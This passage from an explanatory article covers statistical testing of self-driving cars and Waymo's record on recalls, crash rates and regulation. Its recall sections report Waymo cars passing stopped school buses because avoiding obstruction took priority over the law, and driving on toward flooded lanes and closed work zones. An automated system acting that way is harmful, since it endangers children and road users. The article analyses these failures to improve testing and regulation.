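The 1,000 runs without a collision therefore show only that each controller's collision rate is probably below 0.3 percent. Showing that a rate is below one event per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without an event. That limit is close to human drivers' rate of fatal crashes in the United States, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles.

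Each event during the test raises the mileage needed for the same conclusion:

| Events during the test | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show fewer than 1 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 474 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 million |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 775 million |

A controller's true event rate must be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is half the limit, the controller has a 22 percent chance of completing 300 million miles without an event. If it is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74 percent.

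Waymo now drives enough to collect such mileage. It had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo. At that pace, it would drive 300 million miles in about 18 months.

Even 271.3 million miles are too few to show that Waymo cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. Infobae lists two fatal crashes involving a Waymo car up to June 2026, including one in which an empty Waymo car was hit in a pile-up caused by a human driver. Two crashes over that distance give an upper bound of 2.3 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. In August, a pedestrian died in a third crash, in Dallas. None of the three crashes is known to have been the Waymo car's fault.

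The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that the controller stays the same. Miles driven in one city during one dry month are not independent, and they provide little evidence about driving in rain. A company that updates its software every few weeks never drives 300 million miles with one version, so it has to argue that miles driven with earlier versions are evidence about the current one.

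### Scenario tests, rare-event simulation and proof

Most miles contain no hazard and therefore test very little. In *scenario testing*, engineers instead create each hazard on purpose, in a simulator or on a track, and combine the results with the frequency of the hazard on the road:

$$\text{failures per mile} = \sum_i \big(\text{encounters with hazard } i \text{ per mile}\big) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{hazard } i)$$

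If an obstacle turns up once every 10,000 miles, a limit of one collision per 100 million miles allows one collision in 10,000 encounters. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 tests without a collision are enough, instead of 300 million miles of driving. If 20 equally common hazards share the limit and engineers test each separately, each needs 600,000 tests, which is still practical in a simulator.

This saving depends on a complete list of hazards and correct frequencies. A hazard missing from the list adds nothing to the sum, however often it occurs. The tests must also vary speed, weather and the behaviour of other road users as much as real traffic does, and the simulated sensors must make the same errors as real ones.

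*Rare-event simulation* reduces the number of runs further by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than on the road, then correcting for the difference. If conditions *x* have probability *P*(*x*) on the road and *Q*(*x*) in the simulator, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(\text{run } i \text{ fails})\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Suppose the brakes deliver less than 5 m/s² on one trip in 100,000. The engineers give the car weak brakes in half of 10,000 simulated trips, and it crashes in 1,000 of those weak-brake trips. Each crash counts for 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimate is two crashes per million trips, with a standard error of about 3 percent. Ordinary simulation would need more than 500 million trips for the same precision.

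The estimate depends on the figure of one in 100,000 being accurate, and it assumes that weak brakes are the only cause of crashes. None of the 5,000 trips with normal brakes ended in a crash, but by the 3/*n* rule this shows only that the crash rate for such trips is below 6 in 10,000, which is 300 times the estimate. A fault that causes a crash on one in 50,000 trips with normal brakes would probably not show up in 5,000 trips, although it would cause ten times as many crashes as the weak brakes.

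The formally verified stopping distances described earlier can close this gap, because they cover every case within their assumptions, including cases that no tester thought of. If a proof shows that the car always stops in time when its brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², the engineers only need to find out how often the brakes deliver less, and whether the car's software and sensors match the model. They can measure braking on a test track, but it is much harder to measure how often perception software overlooks an obstacle, and a proof about braking does not help with an obstacle the car hasn't detected.

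Companies therefore combine methods. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria for approving a new software version, vehicle or city, on the grounds that no single metric is enough. The aim is an "absence of unreasonable risk", so people must still judge which risks are reasonable.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In Texas and other US states, a driver must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, and stay stopped until its signals end. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars sometimes stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still extended. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

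Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. While a car was stopped for a bus, the software could classify the car as in the way and move it on. The older software had the same feature, but this behaviour began with a release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Millions of miles driven with the older software were therefore no evidence about this fault.

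Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. It corrected all affected cars between 5 and 17 November so that avoiding obstruction no longer takes priority over staying still for the bus. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The case resembles the earlier conflicts between ranked rules, because the cars put a courtesy ahead of a prohibition. But the recall report does not attribute the fault to a numerical cost, and its field for the cause is blank. The wrong priority could have come from a weighted sum, a ranking or ordinary program code. If Waymo's validation layer was running in these cars, it did not catch the violations.

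How rare the 12 citations seem depends on whether they are counted per mile or per encounter with a school bus. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. The citations fell within seven weeks, so there was about one per 1.2 million miles. Waymo has said that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that means 3,000, there was one citation for every 1,750 encounters. There were probably more violations than citations.

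The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused.

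One later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes what happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

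In this case, the car had stopped correctly and moved only after a person gave it a wrong answer. A test of the planner alone would not have found this failure, because the planner received false information. Tests have to include every person and component that can signal to the car that a constraint no longer applies. Engineers could, for example, give the car deliberately wrong answers and check whether it can override them using its own cameras.

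In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 correction had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the correction was in place. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

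The reply has some merit. If the cars met 3,000 buses a week over 20 weeks of school, they had 60,000 encounters without a citation, which would put the citation rate below 1 in 20,000, a large improvement on 1 in 1,750. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it, so the regulator needs the number of violations as well as the number of encounters.

### Crash rates against human drivers

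Over the same period, Waymo's cars had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo publishes its crash rates per million miles alongside a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities. These figures run to June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

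The result for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes in 271.3 million miles, compared with 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. The upper bound on Waymo's rate is 0.029 crashes per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

Comparing crash rates fairly is harder than calculating them. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, leaves freeways out of the human benchmark and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but cannot adjust for the time of day. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that correction, the difference in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it represents actual traffic rather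 than careful driving.

Peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers use the same methods. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of these papers, both by Kusano and colleagues. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. Over 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In a study with Waymo covering 25.3 million miles, the insurer Swiss Re found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims.

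An independent study found a somewhat smaller advantage for Waymo. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the report of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary from IIHS, the insurers' research institute where the three work, adds that the crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher, though this is based on few crashes. The study covers only 64 driverless crashes over about 50 million miles up to 2024, and the judgements about which crashes people would report are subjective.

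Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed Waymo's reports on 78 of its more serious crashes and found that other drivers had caused most of them. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes were nearly always due to excessive caution. A car stopped on a freeway is an obstacle to other drivers, even though it satisfies many safety rules. In one case, a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways entered one by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver who swerved around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

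The school-bus violations in the recall caused no collisions, so none of these crash statistics would reveal them. Mean squared error has a similar limitation, since a brief departure from the lane adds almost nothing to it.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they "may slow but not stop" when they detected a flooded lane that might be impassable. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes an empty car that detected such a lane on 20 April, on a road with a 40 mph limit, and drove on at reduced speed.

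If water is too deep to cross at any speed, the test should measure whether the car stopped before reaching it. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, where the risk falls gradually with speed, but it doesn't help in water that deep. A tester who measured only how much the car slowed would have seen a response to the hazard and might have passed the controller.

As with the buses, Waymo's filing gives no technical cause. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when the cars drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that might flood. It didn't correct the driving software. This is a crude way to enforce a constraint, but it works if the forecasts and maps identify the dangerous roads.

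Construction zones caused similar trouble. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after more than a dozen incidents in which they drove past closure signs into freeway work zones, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). Waymo updated the software, but in November it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes. By then California had barred its cars from freeways, and Waymo had stopped using freeways nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

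### Should the law limit overall risk or forbid specific acts?

A regulator can require a car to be safe overall or prohibit particular acts, such as passing a stopped school bus. Most current rules do some of each.

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. Their main standard is an overall one: the system must pose no unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must also show in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads that the system complies with traffic rules. They must keep monitoring its performance after approval.

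The EU, Britain and the United States backed these rules. A UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects them to take effect in January 2027. Countries in one of the two treaties involved will accept each other's approvals, but the United States belongs only to the other, which has no such arrangement.

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires compliance with traffic law and sets an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of driving. By the 3/*n* rule, showing on the road that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at an average of 25 mph. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard. Under the Act, a vehicle drives legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

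In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA does not approve vehicles in advance but investigates possible defects afterwards. States set many of the specific prohibitions, such as the Texas law on school buses.

The best argument for an overall standard is the number of people it could protect. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 55 more crashes with serious injuries than its cars did over the same miles. A regulator who kept the cars off the road until they never broke a rule would have accepted those crashes. The head of GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, made a similar point in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, complaining that people expect autonomous cars to be flawless but accept human drivers' record.

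Waymo defends its behaviour near school buses in the same way. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer called the cars' performance there superior to that of human drivers, who had been illegally passing school buses more than 10,000 times a year in Austin. He may be right, but that figure is weak evidence unless we also know how often human drivers met a stopped bus.

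Specific prohibitions let a regulator act before anyone is hurt. They are also much easier to test, since 3,000 encounters with school buses without a violation are enough to show a violation rate below 1 in 1,000, while testing a claim about deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. They also protect particular people, such as a child crossing in front of a bus, who gains nothing from a lower rate of collisions at intersections. An overall limit would let a company offset violations around school buses with fewer collisions at intersections.

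Prohibitions cover only the acts that someone has listed, and they can conflict, as when a car can pass a parked van only by crossing a double yellow line. An overall standard also covers harm that no rule anticipated, such as a crash that follows when a car stops on the freeway. There is therefore a strong case for using both, as the UN rules already do.

Under either kind of rule, a regulator cannot demand test results that prove a violation will never happen, because 3/*n* is above zero for every *n*. Before deployment, it can ask for evidence that violations are rare, and for proofs whose assumptions can be measured. Once the cars are on the road, it can treat every violation as a fault to correct, even if average performance is excellent.
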